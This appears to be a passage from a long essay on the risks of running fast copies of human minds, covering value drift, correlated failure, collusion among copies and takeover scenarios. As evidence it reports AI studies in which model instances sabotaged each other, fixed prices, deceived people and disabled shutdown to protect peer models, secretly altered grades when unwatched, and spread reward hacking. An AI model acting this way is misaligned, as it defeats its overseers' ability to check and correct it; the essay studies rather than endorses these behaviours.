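
A language model's character can change much faster than a person's. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models each play several hundred characters and recorded the models' internal activity. This activity varied most with how closely a character resembled the models' usual helpful assistant. They then measured where the models fell on that scale during long conversations.

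During coding and writing tasks, the models stayed close to the assistant persona. They moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, and the further they moved, the more likely they were to go along with delusions or encourage a user's isolation. Lu and colleagues cut harmful replies by roughly half by keeping the models' internal activity within its usual range, without making the models noticeably less capable.

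Copies can also cause drift in one another. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two instances of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, they nearly always turned to discussing consciousness, and often moved on to gratitude and spiritual bliss, though nobody had trained them to. Each instance seems to have reinforced a tendency they already shared. A group of copies of one person, left alone for a subjective century, might reinforce that person's tendencies in the same way.

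The comparison with people has limits. When a model playing the hotelier slides back toward the assistant, it stops being a good copy of the hotelier, whose values haven't changed. An engineer can correct that by pulling the model's activity back into range. But if a faithful copy changes its mind after decades of experience, the original would have done the same, and pulling the copy back would amount to overruling a person.

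### Whose approval counts

Most people are glad they no longer have the values they had at 15. If a copy's values change over a century and it approves of the change, perhaps it has matured and its owner has nothing to correct.

In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one commenter expected a fast copy to diverge quickly from its original. Wyeth answered that we usually endorse the way our values change over time. The commenter thought this was about 70% a tautology, since people prefer the values they now have, and about 20% a habit of justifying ourselves afterwards. Only the last 10% was real agreement, which the earlier self would have shared. The commenter could imagine a version of themselves a few hundred years on that they would find horrifying. Wyeth replied that his past self does endorse him, including his lasting wish to play with swords.

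*Personality Change, Well-Being and Authenticity*, a meta-analysis of 16 samples with 24,000 participants, found that people whose traits changed tended to feel more authentic. That fits Wyeth's view, but it doesn't answer the commenter, because only the later self reports the feeling.

The owner can start a fresh copy from the original file, show it what the long-running copy now believes and has done, and ask whether it approves. This is an advantage over judging a living person, whose earlier self can't be consulted. But a copy with a century of practice may be very good at persuading its younger self, so the fresh copy should see a record of the older copy's conduct before it hears any arguments.

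The owner should also compare the copy with how it was on its first day, not just the week before, because small changes add up. If its concern for strangers weakens by 1% a year, each year's copy may find the change too small to worry about. But about half the concern will be left after seventy years, and less than one part in 20,000 after a thousand.

Disagreement about endorsement partly reflects the dispute between Dai and his critic Vladimir Slepnev, an AI alignment writer who posts as cousin_it. Dai distrusts first instincts in unfamiliar situations, while Slepnev trusted them more than reflection. Slepnev called reflection "divergent and unsafe", meaning that the longer people reason from the same starting point, the further apart they end up.

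Argument has both improved and corrupted people's values. Many people felt instinctively that slavery was natural, and argument helped to change their minds. But argument also persuaded educated people that they should kill whole classes of their neighbors. Rohin Shah, who took part in the same discussions, thought explicit reasoning had helped people cope well with a world very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai partly agreed, but suspected that only a small fraction of people would eventually reason their way to good answers, even with plenty of time and friendly company.

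Dai admitted that the compromise of using instinct and reflection to check each other can fail. Both may be wrong in the same direction, as happens when people reason toward what they already want, or a person may feel so certain of one that they ignore the other. An ambitious copy considering whether it should take charge could easily fail in both ways. Long isolation would make this worse, because instincts weaken with repetition, while a chain of reasoning can keep growing for as long as the copy runs.

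For an owner, Slepnev's rule seems better for actions and Dai's for beliefs. A copy can think whatever it likes about the future of humanity, but if a conclusion would have disgusted it on its first day, it shouldn't act on that conclusion until other people have agreed. This would delay some real moral progress, but humans could still make that progress at their own pace, and they could not undo a massacre.

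A deeper difficulty, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), is that there are many ways to imagine a person reflecting under ideal conditions, with full information and unlimited time, and they may lead to different values. This is a problem for the common view that people should value whatever they would value after such reflection. The hotelier might come out of a century in a monastery with one set of values and out of a century in a parliament with another. The facts about the hotelier today may not settle which set counts, and if a further round of reflection chooses between them, the same question arises about that round. Carlsmith argues that people may have to decide what to stand for instead of discovering it.

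Wyeth also doubts that one person's values would always end up the same, and guesses that the result depends on the person's surroundings. If so, whoever designs a copy's surroundings partly chooses its values, even if the owner promises to respect whatever the copy concludes.

### Keeping each life short

The simplest precaution is to stop the copy before it has time to change and start again from the original file. At a speed factor of 1,000, a run of one subjective week takes ten minutes. The copy is then never more than a subjective week older than the one its owner tested, and it has little time to be harmed by loneliness. Wyeth suggests a far shorter run, in which a copy spends twenty seconds warning its original which of their present thoughts they will soon regret.

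A restarted copy loses everything it has learned. Each new run has to begin by reading its predecessors' notes, and if that takes two days of every seven, the owner loses more than a quarter of the work. Notes are also a poor substitute for learning, as Byrnes argued about language models. A surgeon who woke up every Monday with no memory of last week's operations would improve very slowly, however good her notes were. The original file also goes out of date, so after ten calendar years every run begins with a person who has missed ten years of news.

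Notes can also carry the drift that the restarts are meant to prevent. If each copy shifts the project slightly and explains why, the five hundredth will inherit 499 sets of reasons from someone it trusts completely. The notes will then reflect nearly ten years of accumulated changes, even though no copy has aged more than a week. Someone outside has to read them, which at ten pages a run means about 1,400 pages a day.

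Paul Christiano has described a way to organize such short lives, which he calls HCH. A person gets a question and a limited time to answer it, perhaps an hour. They can pass parts of the question to copies of themselves, who can do the same in turn. If everyone asks five sub-questions and the chain goes six levels down, 19,531 copies together do more than two years of thinking. Each works for at most an hour, which is too short a time to become bitter, grandiose or bored.

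The scheme works only for questions that divide into pieces small enough for a newcomer to understand. Checking a long contract can probably be divided this way, but judging whether a negotiator is bluffing may depend on having known them for months. Nobody in the chain sees the whole problem, so the final answer could be one that every participant would have rejected if they had seen how it was reached. If the owner divides the work more finely to prevent drift, each person has less chance to notice and refuse something they think is wrong.

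Dai proposed the opposite arrangement, in which copies live for as long as they need to in a safe, familiar and supportive virtual home. They would have other people for company and no contact with anyone trying to manipulate them. A powerful AI would then aim at whatever these people would eventually conclude. Because running them for so long would take too much computing power, the AI would start by learning from ordinary humans as a rough guide, and could later stop relying on them if they became corrupted.

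Shah objected that he would often trust real people facing a situation over sheltered ones reasoning about it from a distance. Christiano answered that the sheltered people could choose any experience they thought they needed, once they were ready for it. Two other worries are harder to answer. Slepnev has pointed out that the copies might work out that they are in a simulation and behave strategically. Dai himself raised the worry that they might look after themselves instead of the humans outside. A copy in such a home also can't run a hotel chain or a ministry, since those jobs consist largely of dealing with people who want to influence it.

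Short runs suit work that comes in separate pieces, and a sheltered home suits slow questions about what to value. Neither suits a job that needs years of experience in contact with the world, which is where an owner would most want a fast and brilliant copy. For that job, the adult studies offer some support for a run of up to about ten subjective years, with companions running at the same speed and regular comparison with a fresh copy. At 1,000 times human speed, ten subjective years pass in less than four days. At ten times human speed, they would take a calendar year, so the copy's human colleagues could notice a change in its values before it had gone far.

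## Deciding how many copies of one person to run

A fast copy needs companions that run at its own speed. More copies of the same person are the easiest to provide, because the owner already has the file and has tested it. Nine copies of the hotelier could keep one another company, share the work and outvote any copy that went wrong, though the voting helps only if they go wrong at different times.

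### Nine officials and nine copies

Suppose nine different officials govern by majority vote, and each independently has a 10% chance of abusing power. The chance that at least five of them do, forming an abusive majority, is about 0.09%. Now suppose the nine are copies of one such official and all respond alike. Because of this correlated failure, either all nine abuse power or none do, so the chance of an abusive majority is 10%, more than a hundred times higher.

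| Who holds the nine posts | At least one abuser | Abusive majority | All nine abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine different people | 61% | 0.09% | one in a billion |
| Three people, three copies of each | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Nine copies of one person | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average number of abusers is 0.9 in every row, so copying doesn't add abusers on average, but it does mean that either all the copies of a person are abusers or none are. Copies are therefore safer when one abuser could do terrible damage alone. If each of the nine could release a deadly virus, for example, an owner should prefer nine copies, with a 10% chance of including an abuser, to nine different people, with a 61% chance. But copies are riskier where people are supposed to check one another. If one official keeps the accounts and another audits them, the chance that both are corrupt is 1% for two different people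 and 10% for two copies.

Copying can also help when one well-tested mind replaces several doubtful ones. In the earlier screening example, 30% of candidates would have abused power, and two good tests cut this to 2.6%. Nine unscreened candidates would have a 9.9% chance of forming an abusive majority, compared with 2.6% for nine copies of one screened person. But if the owner could screen nine different people equally well, the chance would fall to about 1 in 700,000. Copying one mind therefore makes the most sense when the testing is too slow or expensive to repeat on other people.

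### How alike copies would stay

Copies that have had different experiences may respond differently. Suppose each copy has some chance of having changed enough to decide independently, with its own 10% risk of abuse, while the unchanged copies all still give the same answer.

| Chance that a copy has changed | Abusive majority among nine |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 75% | 1.3% |
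| 90% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.09% |

Most of the danger remains even when half the copies have changed. The table also assumes that they change in unrelated ways. Nine copies who spend ten years in the same building, flattered by the same people, may all change in the same direction, which could raise the risk above 10%.

AI agents that run on one model give some idea of how alike similar minds can be. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents starting work on a computer game gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group of agents had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, although they could talk to each other, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Other agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Many of them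 decided to check it thirty times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 accepted. None of them meant any harm, but a plan that might have worked for one agent failed because so many used it. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ more, because they will have different backgrounds.

Identical twins are the nearest human comparison, and how alike they are depends on what researchers measure. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) had twins decide how many of 20 points to put into a group fund rather than keep. The fund grew by 60% before four players shared it equally. In 98 pairs of identical twins, the twins' contributions correlated at 0.05 when they didn't know what the other players had given, and at 0.21 when the others had been generous. Identical twins were much more alike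 in crime records. *Genetics and Crime* reports a correlation of 0.81 for offending up to age 19, compared with 0.61 in fraternal twins, who are genetically no closer than ordinary siblings.

Abuse of office is probably more like a criminal record, which reflects years of choices, than like one decision in a game, which depends a lot on mood and guesswork. If nine people were as alike as the crime figure implies, and each had a 10% chance of abusing power, a majority of them would abuse it about 8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, that would fall to about 1.4%.

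Copies should start out more alike than twins. *Genetics and Crime* attributes 41% of the differences in offending to genes, 40% to upbringing and other surroundings that twins share, and 19% to experiences they don't share. *A Swedish national twin study of criminal behavior* (2015), which covered 21,603 pairs of twins, found a similar genetic share of 45% for all criminal convictions. Two copies have the same genes, surroundings and experiences up to the moment of the scan. An owner who wants them to differ will have to give them different work, different colleagues and a lot of time, which conflicts with the advice to keep each run short.

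### Whether copies would collude

Copies could also deliberately help one another against their owner. They might have the same aims, particularly if the hotelier wants the hotels built and doesn't mind who owns them. They would also be good at predicting one another. The hotelier could even settle on a plan before the scan, and every copy would remember it. An owner who read all their messages would find no trace of an agreement.

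Identical twins can already coordinate a little without communicating. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* tested whether children aged 7 to 13 could give the same answers as their sibling without discussing them. The 53 pairs of identical twins agreed more often than the 85 pairs of fraternal twins or the 42 pairs of unrelated same-age children raised together.

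There is also an argument that identical reasoners should cooperate even if they are selfish. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the players are copies who are bound to make the same choice, they will get either $3 each or $1 each, so each should cooperate.

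Cooperating can be the better choice even if the copies aren't perfectly alike. If *q* is the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, cooperating yields 3*q* on average and defecting yields *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Many people reject this argument for cooperating because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Whether or not the other copy has cooperated, defecting earns more money. The scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who accepted the argument, put a version of the game to 20 friends in 1983, and 14 of them defected. An owner needs to know which side the original is on, because the copies will probably all be on the same side. The owner could find out by having two fresh copies play for something they both want.

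Cooperation between copies is a problem for an owner who relies on them to report one another. The owner is in the position of the police in the original prisoner's dilemma story, who want the two prisoners to betray each other. A larger reward for informing would help to some extent. If betraying a loyal partner paid $50 instead of $5, copies who accept the argument would stay silent only if *q* was above 96%. But no reward would persuade two copies to inform if both accept the argument and are certain they will choose alike.

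However, each copy is self-interested on its own behalf. If there is one penthouse and nine copies, all nine will want it, and none will remember ever having been the junior partner. Identical twins show both cooperation and competition. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, and found that identical pairs tended to cooperate more often and for longer. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) had 55 pairs of twins in Singapore, aged 7 to 9, pull on an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns winning, the fraternal pairs competed more, as expected. But when success always rewarded both children, the identical pairs were markedly more competitive, and they fought over which end of the apparatus each would use. Loh and Elliott suggest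 that neither twin was securely dominant. Copies would have the same problem, since no difference in age or talent would settle which one was in charge.

I would put only moderate weight on the twin studies. Twins grow up together and usually love each other, which could explain the extra cooperation even if their genes play no part. Two copies may first meet as adults, but they share every memory up to the scan. The stakes in these studies were also tiny. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that game show contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake.

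Collusion doesn't require a special bond. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, experimenters paired children at random and gave them stickers for each star they reported rolling on dice nobody else could see. Children were more likely to cheat when both partners gained from a lie than when only the liar did. If an owner pays a group of copies one bonus for joint results, each copy has a reason to overlook the others' dishonesty.

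### Instances of one model

Several studies in 2025 and 2026 tested whether instances of the same AI model work together, and found that it depended mostly on what each instance had to gain. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. But being alike didn't make the agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Although they could also talk there, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their returns.

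Copies of one model have fought each other when their tasks conflicted. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The instances soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them, and they locked each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those truces, the instances agreed to hold a speed contest between the languages, and the losers then gave up the task their users had set. This ended the conflict peacefully, but the instances had decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

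Knowing that the other players are copies doesn't seem to have a consistent effect. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four instances of a model play a game like the one Hiraishi gave to twins, and told some groups that they were playing against themselves. Compared with groups that weren't told, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed as much as 2.5 points more out of 10 when instructed to put the common good first, and Llama 4 contributed less when instructed to be selfish. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. More reasoning may not help either, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models built to reason before answering tended to rely on others' contributions in such games.

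The evidence that models protect each other is more worrying. All eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes deceived people or disabled a shutdown mechanism to save another model, without being asked to. They did so in up to 99% of cases when the other model had been cooperative. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models assigned to grade others pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. The protected model didn't have to be a copy, so this may be loyalty to a colleague or to AI systems in general. Either way, it is a bad sign for any plan to have copies supervise each other.

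### Cheating that spreads

One member's cheating can also lead others to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them instances of a single OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

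If nine people in an office each had a 7% chance of cheating and no influence on one another, a majority would cheat about 0.02% of the time. But the chance that at least one of them cheats is 48%. If nearly all the others would follow after seeing the cheat succeed, their individual honesty would tell us little about how the office will behave. Nine different people would be just as risky as nine copies if they were equally quick to follow a bad example.

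Rejecting cheats didn't always stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. No honest program could pass, so the cheat also showed them something that worked. Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

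Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. When no work was labeled as accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

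The cheating habit persisted more within a single conversation. Agents that had seen a successful cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. This somewhat supports restarting copies often, since most of the bad influence didn't carry over through the notes.

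These experiments show that a group of similar minds can behave far worse than its members do alone, but they don't show that similarity is the reason, because Vaid didn't compare teams of one model with mixed teams. They are also weak evidence about copies of a person. The agents had nothing to gain for themselves, and a human professional would probably not go from 7% to 94% after seeing one colleague get away with cheating. Character mattered a great deal even among models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If the hotelier is like that, every copy will be too, and their similarity will benefit the owner.

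### Copying many different people

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth proposed copying more than ten people as a safeguard, relying on the decent ones to restrain any sociopaths. The arithmetic supports this. If two in seven people would abuse great power, the higher of the earlier estimates, a random group of 11 would have an abusive majority 6.3% of the time, and a random group of 101 about three times in a million.

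Those figures assume that the people differ from one another, but a cautious owner will tend to choose people who are alike. Wyeth wants the first few batches chosen for their competence in philosophy. Dai objected that such people would be unrepresentative, for instance because far more of them would be atheists. A hundred people picked with the same test will also share whatever it overlooks. It would be safer to have several independent groups choose, each by its own methods, even if some of the choices were a little worse.

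An honest majority also has to speak up. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* offers encouraging evidence that honesty, like cheating, can spread through a group. But honest members have little effect if they stay silent. In Vaid's networks, a quarter of the agents were honest ones planted by the experimenter. Cheating reached 30% when they said nothing and 12% when they posted warnings. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate did and 2 when two did. So a few people who object early may do more to prevent cheating than a large majority who behave well but say nothing.

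The harder problem is that the majority may not have the power to stop anyone. One commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that democracies stay stable partly because the people could overthrow the government, which copies locked in somebody's private servers couldn't do. A majority also means little if one of the hundred copies can run faster than the rest or make a million more of itself. Wyeth's reply therefore works only if the hundred start with roughly equal power and can see what the others are doing.

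The copies would also have to start at about the same time. Dai asked why the first people copied would choose to copy everyone else once they had gained power. Wyeth admitted that he couldn't guarantee it but said that if he were among the first, he would probably try to upload many people he trusted in the second batch. He may well mean it, but a safeguard against untrustworthy copies shouldn't depend on the first copy keeping its word. The owner would have to scan the whole group before switching on any of the copies.

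## Foreseeing which personalities multiply when minds can be copied

A hundred different people who start with equal power will not stay equal if employers can order more copies of the ones they like best. Within a few years, this copy selection might leave most of the population descended from three or four of the hundred, even if nobody's character changes.

Suppose 1% of copies share some trait, such as a willingness to work through the night. Their number grows by 10% a round, while everyone else's grows by 5%. The ratio of night workers to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.05 each round, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.05) rounds, or about 99. If a round takes a week, night workers make up half the population in under two years. By then there are also about 125 times as many of the others as before, so counting only them would give no warning of the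 shift.

| Share at the start | Rounds to reach half | Time, at one round a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1.9 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 149 | 2.9 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 297 | 5.7 years |

In reality the advantage would probably shrink as the type spread, because willingness to work nights is worth less to an employer when half the workforce already does it. But even a temporary advantage could undo a lot of screening. In the earlier example, two good tests cut the share of people who would abuse power from 30% to 2.6%. If employers then happened to copy the abusers at 10% a round and everyone else at 5%, abusers would be half the population after 78 rounds. If everyone else had the advantage instead, the abusers' share would fall to about 0.07% over the same period. The share of abusers could therefore depend more on what employers look for when they order copies than on the tests.

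A copy can also be trustworthy toward some people but not others. It might never steal from its employer but still help the employer cheat customers. Or it might do anything to protect other copies of the same person and care about nobody else. Copy selection can strengthen one of these loyalties while weakening another.

### The workers Hanson expects

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) explains how selection would work using the example of a contract lawyer. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and even as wages fall, she agrees to a copy whenever its life would seem worth living on the wages available. The wage for contract law therefore drops to about the lowest that any such lawyer will accept, and many of the world's contract lawyers are copies of her, though others who wanted more money may be just as good at the job. Lenders would speed this up by looking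 for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay the cost of their hardware.

Hanson expects that people who copied themselves just because they liked the idea would multiply at first but eventually lose out, as would people who were too reluctant to copy themselves. The most successful would make copies when it was profitable. For example, a hotelier who saw each copy as an investment would do better than one who wanted a city full of hoteliers.

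In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson writes that most copies would come from the thousand people best suited to the work, though he told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it would be a few hundred. The copies would be workaholics as able as Olympic medalists or heads of state, working perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day for little more than the cost of running them. At any moment, most would be "spurs", which do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. People would refuse this if they thought of ending as death, but might accept it if they thought of it as forgetting an afternoon.

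Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) describes an extreme case in which an employer sends one copy of a person on vacation every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every worker remembers almost constant vacation, even though 99.9% of the copies are at work. People who object to such arrangements don't stop them, because employers copy someone else instead.

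Hanson expects these workers to be more honest and law-abiding than people today. Most would have lived for at least 50 subjective years, and he expects older minds to lie less and commit fewer crimes. All the copies of one person would also form a clan that is legally liable for what each member does, which gives the clan a reason to prevent misconduct. If this is right, selection makes copies more trustworthy toward their employers and their clan. But Hanson also expects them to behave like people who get and keep power today, who promote themselves more, flatter their bosses more and criticize them less. A copy that never steals from its company might therefore still keep quiet about a dangerous product.

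It is less clear that people in general would be safe. Hanson hopes that humans would live off their investments like retirees, and that copies would leave them alone because both groups would rely on the same courts and banks. After debating Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of copies exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied that he had meant 30% at most.

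### Breeding for obedience

Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about which people employers would choose to copy. In a review for Econlib (2016), he asked why they wouldn't pick the most robot-like humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In another piece for Econlib (2016), he compared such copies to farm animals, which people have bred for docility, and saw little reason to fear an organized rebellion. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he argued that obedient slaves are also cheaper to own because the owner doesn't have to spend money frightening them.

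Without this selection, Caplan would be far more worried. He calculated that if each generation of copies had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, assuming about 100 generations in that year. If copies ran 1,000 times faster than humans and a generation took 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations and an 18% chance, which is still high.

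In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labor, and that people who have to think carefully, take the initiative or inspire others need different motives. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must expect decent treatment, unless somebody kills them against their will. This second argument covers only the start, because an owner who has the file can break a promise made to the person who was scanned.

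The disagreement is hard to settle because, as Caplan says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, everything depends on which people employers copy, and no standard theory predicts that. Both men may be right about different jobs. An owner who needs a million copies to check invoices would probably choose someone docile. But they would want initiative and confidence in a copy that runs a ministry or a hotel chain, so selection for docility would give the least protection against the copies with the most power.

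Even where Caplan is right, docility mostly protects the employer. A copy that would never rebel would probably also obey an order to fire on a crowd. The subordinate models in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiments had the same weakness.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), the researcher Carl Shulman argued that competition would favor superorganisms, whose members will die for the group. Such a group could do several things that self-interested copies would resist:

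- It could save a copy at its most alert, start a fresh one from that file for every short task, and delete each one afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.
- It could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep those who learned best, delete the rest and repeat the process. It could also experiment with changes to the emulation software, most of which would damage the mind.
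- It could test one saved file exhaustively for loyalty, make any number of copies from it, and delete each copy before its values had time to change.

In a competitive market, even a modest advantage would be enough to displace ordinary copies. Suppose a computer costs $100 a day to rent and an ordinary copy earns $100 a day. If a member of a superorganism earns $110 on the same machine, the group can offer $105 for it, and the ordinary copy can no longer pay for the computer it needs to run.

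Some people already have attitudes that would let their copies accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third leaned toward saying the person survives, and slightly fewer toward saying the person dies. Someone who regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as a soldier does. Even a selfish person who cares equally about two copies of themselves that will exist tomorrow has a reason to make each copy care about the other.

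A country could ban all this, but Shulman expected that a rival without such rules might quickly outgrow it. He also thought superorganisms would be more willing to start a war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. To ordinary people that would be a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace the dead by copying the survivors. Hanson's guess is that an economy of copies would double every month, and at that rate the superorganism would recover its numbers in a little over three months.

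The greatest danger is political, because a ruler could fill the army, the police and the civil service with copies of one tested file and replace each copy before it had second thoughts. There might even be enough copies for one to watch each of the other residents. As Svolik's figures showed, insiders are the main threat to most dictators, but a ruler with a government of identical loyalists would have much less to fear from them.

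Shulman thought that the same abilities could also help rivals keep agreements. Suppose two hostile countries, each governed by its own superorganism, want to ban a dangerous technology. They could send out joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, running on computers that both can examine. The teams would send only short, public messages, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Regularly restoring the inspectors from saved files would stop them from carrying military secrets home. A larger alliance of this kind might prevent wars, or limit the competition that produced superorganisms.

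Shulman expected superorganisms to make it easier for one group to take over the world, which would be terrible if the group had bad values. But he also expected them to reduce the risk that unrestrained competition would destroy everything people value. He recommended choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations with great care, because their character might last. Members of a superorganism would be extremely trustworthy toward one another, but toward an employer only while the group agreed with the employer. Competition alone would give them no reason to care about anyone outside the group.

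### Hanson's reply

In his October 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson pointed out that both species and human organizations share values much more on small scales than on large ones. A team, for example, is usually more united than a nation. He doubted that values are a small, separate part of a mind that can be copied while the rest adapts to its job. Copies who did different work might come to want different things, and it could take a lot of work to find and correct every difference.

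He also argued that a group that keeps restarting from one file would learn slowly. If one copy becomes an excellent plumber and another an excellent judge, there may be no way to merge them into a mind with both skills. Copies of a mind that is fairly good at everything would lose to specialists in each job. And since evolution has long shaped people to be loyal to their teams, making them even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

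Finally, Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. A person could agree before copying that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Such agreements would favor people who accept these terms peacefully, but they wouldn't need to be devoted to a group. Hanson granted that many copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but he saw no reason for this to produce a single group spanning the whole civilization.

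The argument about learning is strong. Shulman suggests saving new files after a copy has learned something, which preserves one copy's skills but doesn't combine the skills of several. A superorganism would have to choose between keeping its members identical and letting them become experts. The historical argument is weaker. No nation has ever been able to duplicate a loyal citizen, so the failure of large groups to share values in the past may be weak evidence about groups that can copy their members.

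Contracts also need someone to enforce them. If one clan supplies the judges and the soldiers, other clans' property is only as safe as that clan allows. Hanson's reply gives good reason to doubt that market competition would produce one world-spanning superorganism, but a group large enough to staff an army could still carry out a coup.

Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, is closer to Shulman's position than Hanson's reply suggests. Its clans borrow money, bear legal liability and negotiate in politics as units, and most copies exist for only a few hours. The remaining difference is motive, since a short-lived copy (a "spur") that ends calmly because it thinks of ending as forgetting may not want to die in its clan's war.

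### Work without play, and the race to upgrade

Even peaceful competition could remove much of what makes copies worth having. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined such a world, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in *The Future of Human Evolution*. People like humor, friendship, art and sport because these tastes once helped their ancestors survive or reproduce. If minds can earn the money for more copies of themselves through nonstop drudgery, minds that care only about work will replace those that take time to play.

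In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the "Mindless Outsourcers", uploads start paying companies to do parts of their thinking, first arithmetic, then language, then personal decisions. More efficient rivals gradually outcompete the uploads who prefer to think for themselves. The result might be a rich and complicated civilization in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom argued only that we have no good grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value, not that either scenario would happen.

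The outsourcers would stop being faithful copies early on, but perfectly faithful copies could also produce a world without play if employers copied only people who already had no interest in it. Such people might serve an employer well. How they would treat everyone else is harder to predict, since many people learn to care about strangers through friendships and pastimes outside work.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, feared that employers would strip copies of every thought except the task at hand. Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that such workers would do badly, because breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who ignore office politics often lose out to those who don't. This is a good reason to expect the early copies to stay recognizably human, though Hanson did not promise that this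 would last.

*3. Uploading* describes a more violent competition, in which uploads race to improve themselves and the winner runs everything. Dearnaley imagines someone who uploads early and reaches an IQ of 1,000, only to find that a person with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. This shows that the winner might be unscrupulous, but concluding that the least scrupulous would usually win also requires showing that scruples slow people down.

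Reckless people would probably outcompete careful ones at upgrading their own minds. Salamon noted that an arms race encourages people to give up safety for speed. Suppose each upgrade makes a mind 10% more productive, and a careful person tests each one for three months while a reckless person tests for one. After a year, the careful person is 1.46 times as productive as before and the reckless one 3.14 times, unless an upgrade has driven them mad. The careful person would still win with a large enough head start. The race doesn't reward being trustworthy, except perhaps toward allies the racer still needs. It would be milder among faithful copies, because they could compete for faster hardware and greater numbers but could not redesign their own minds.

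### Buyers who want honest workers

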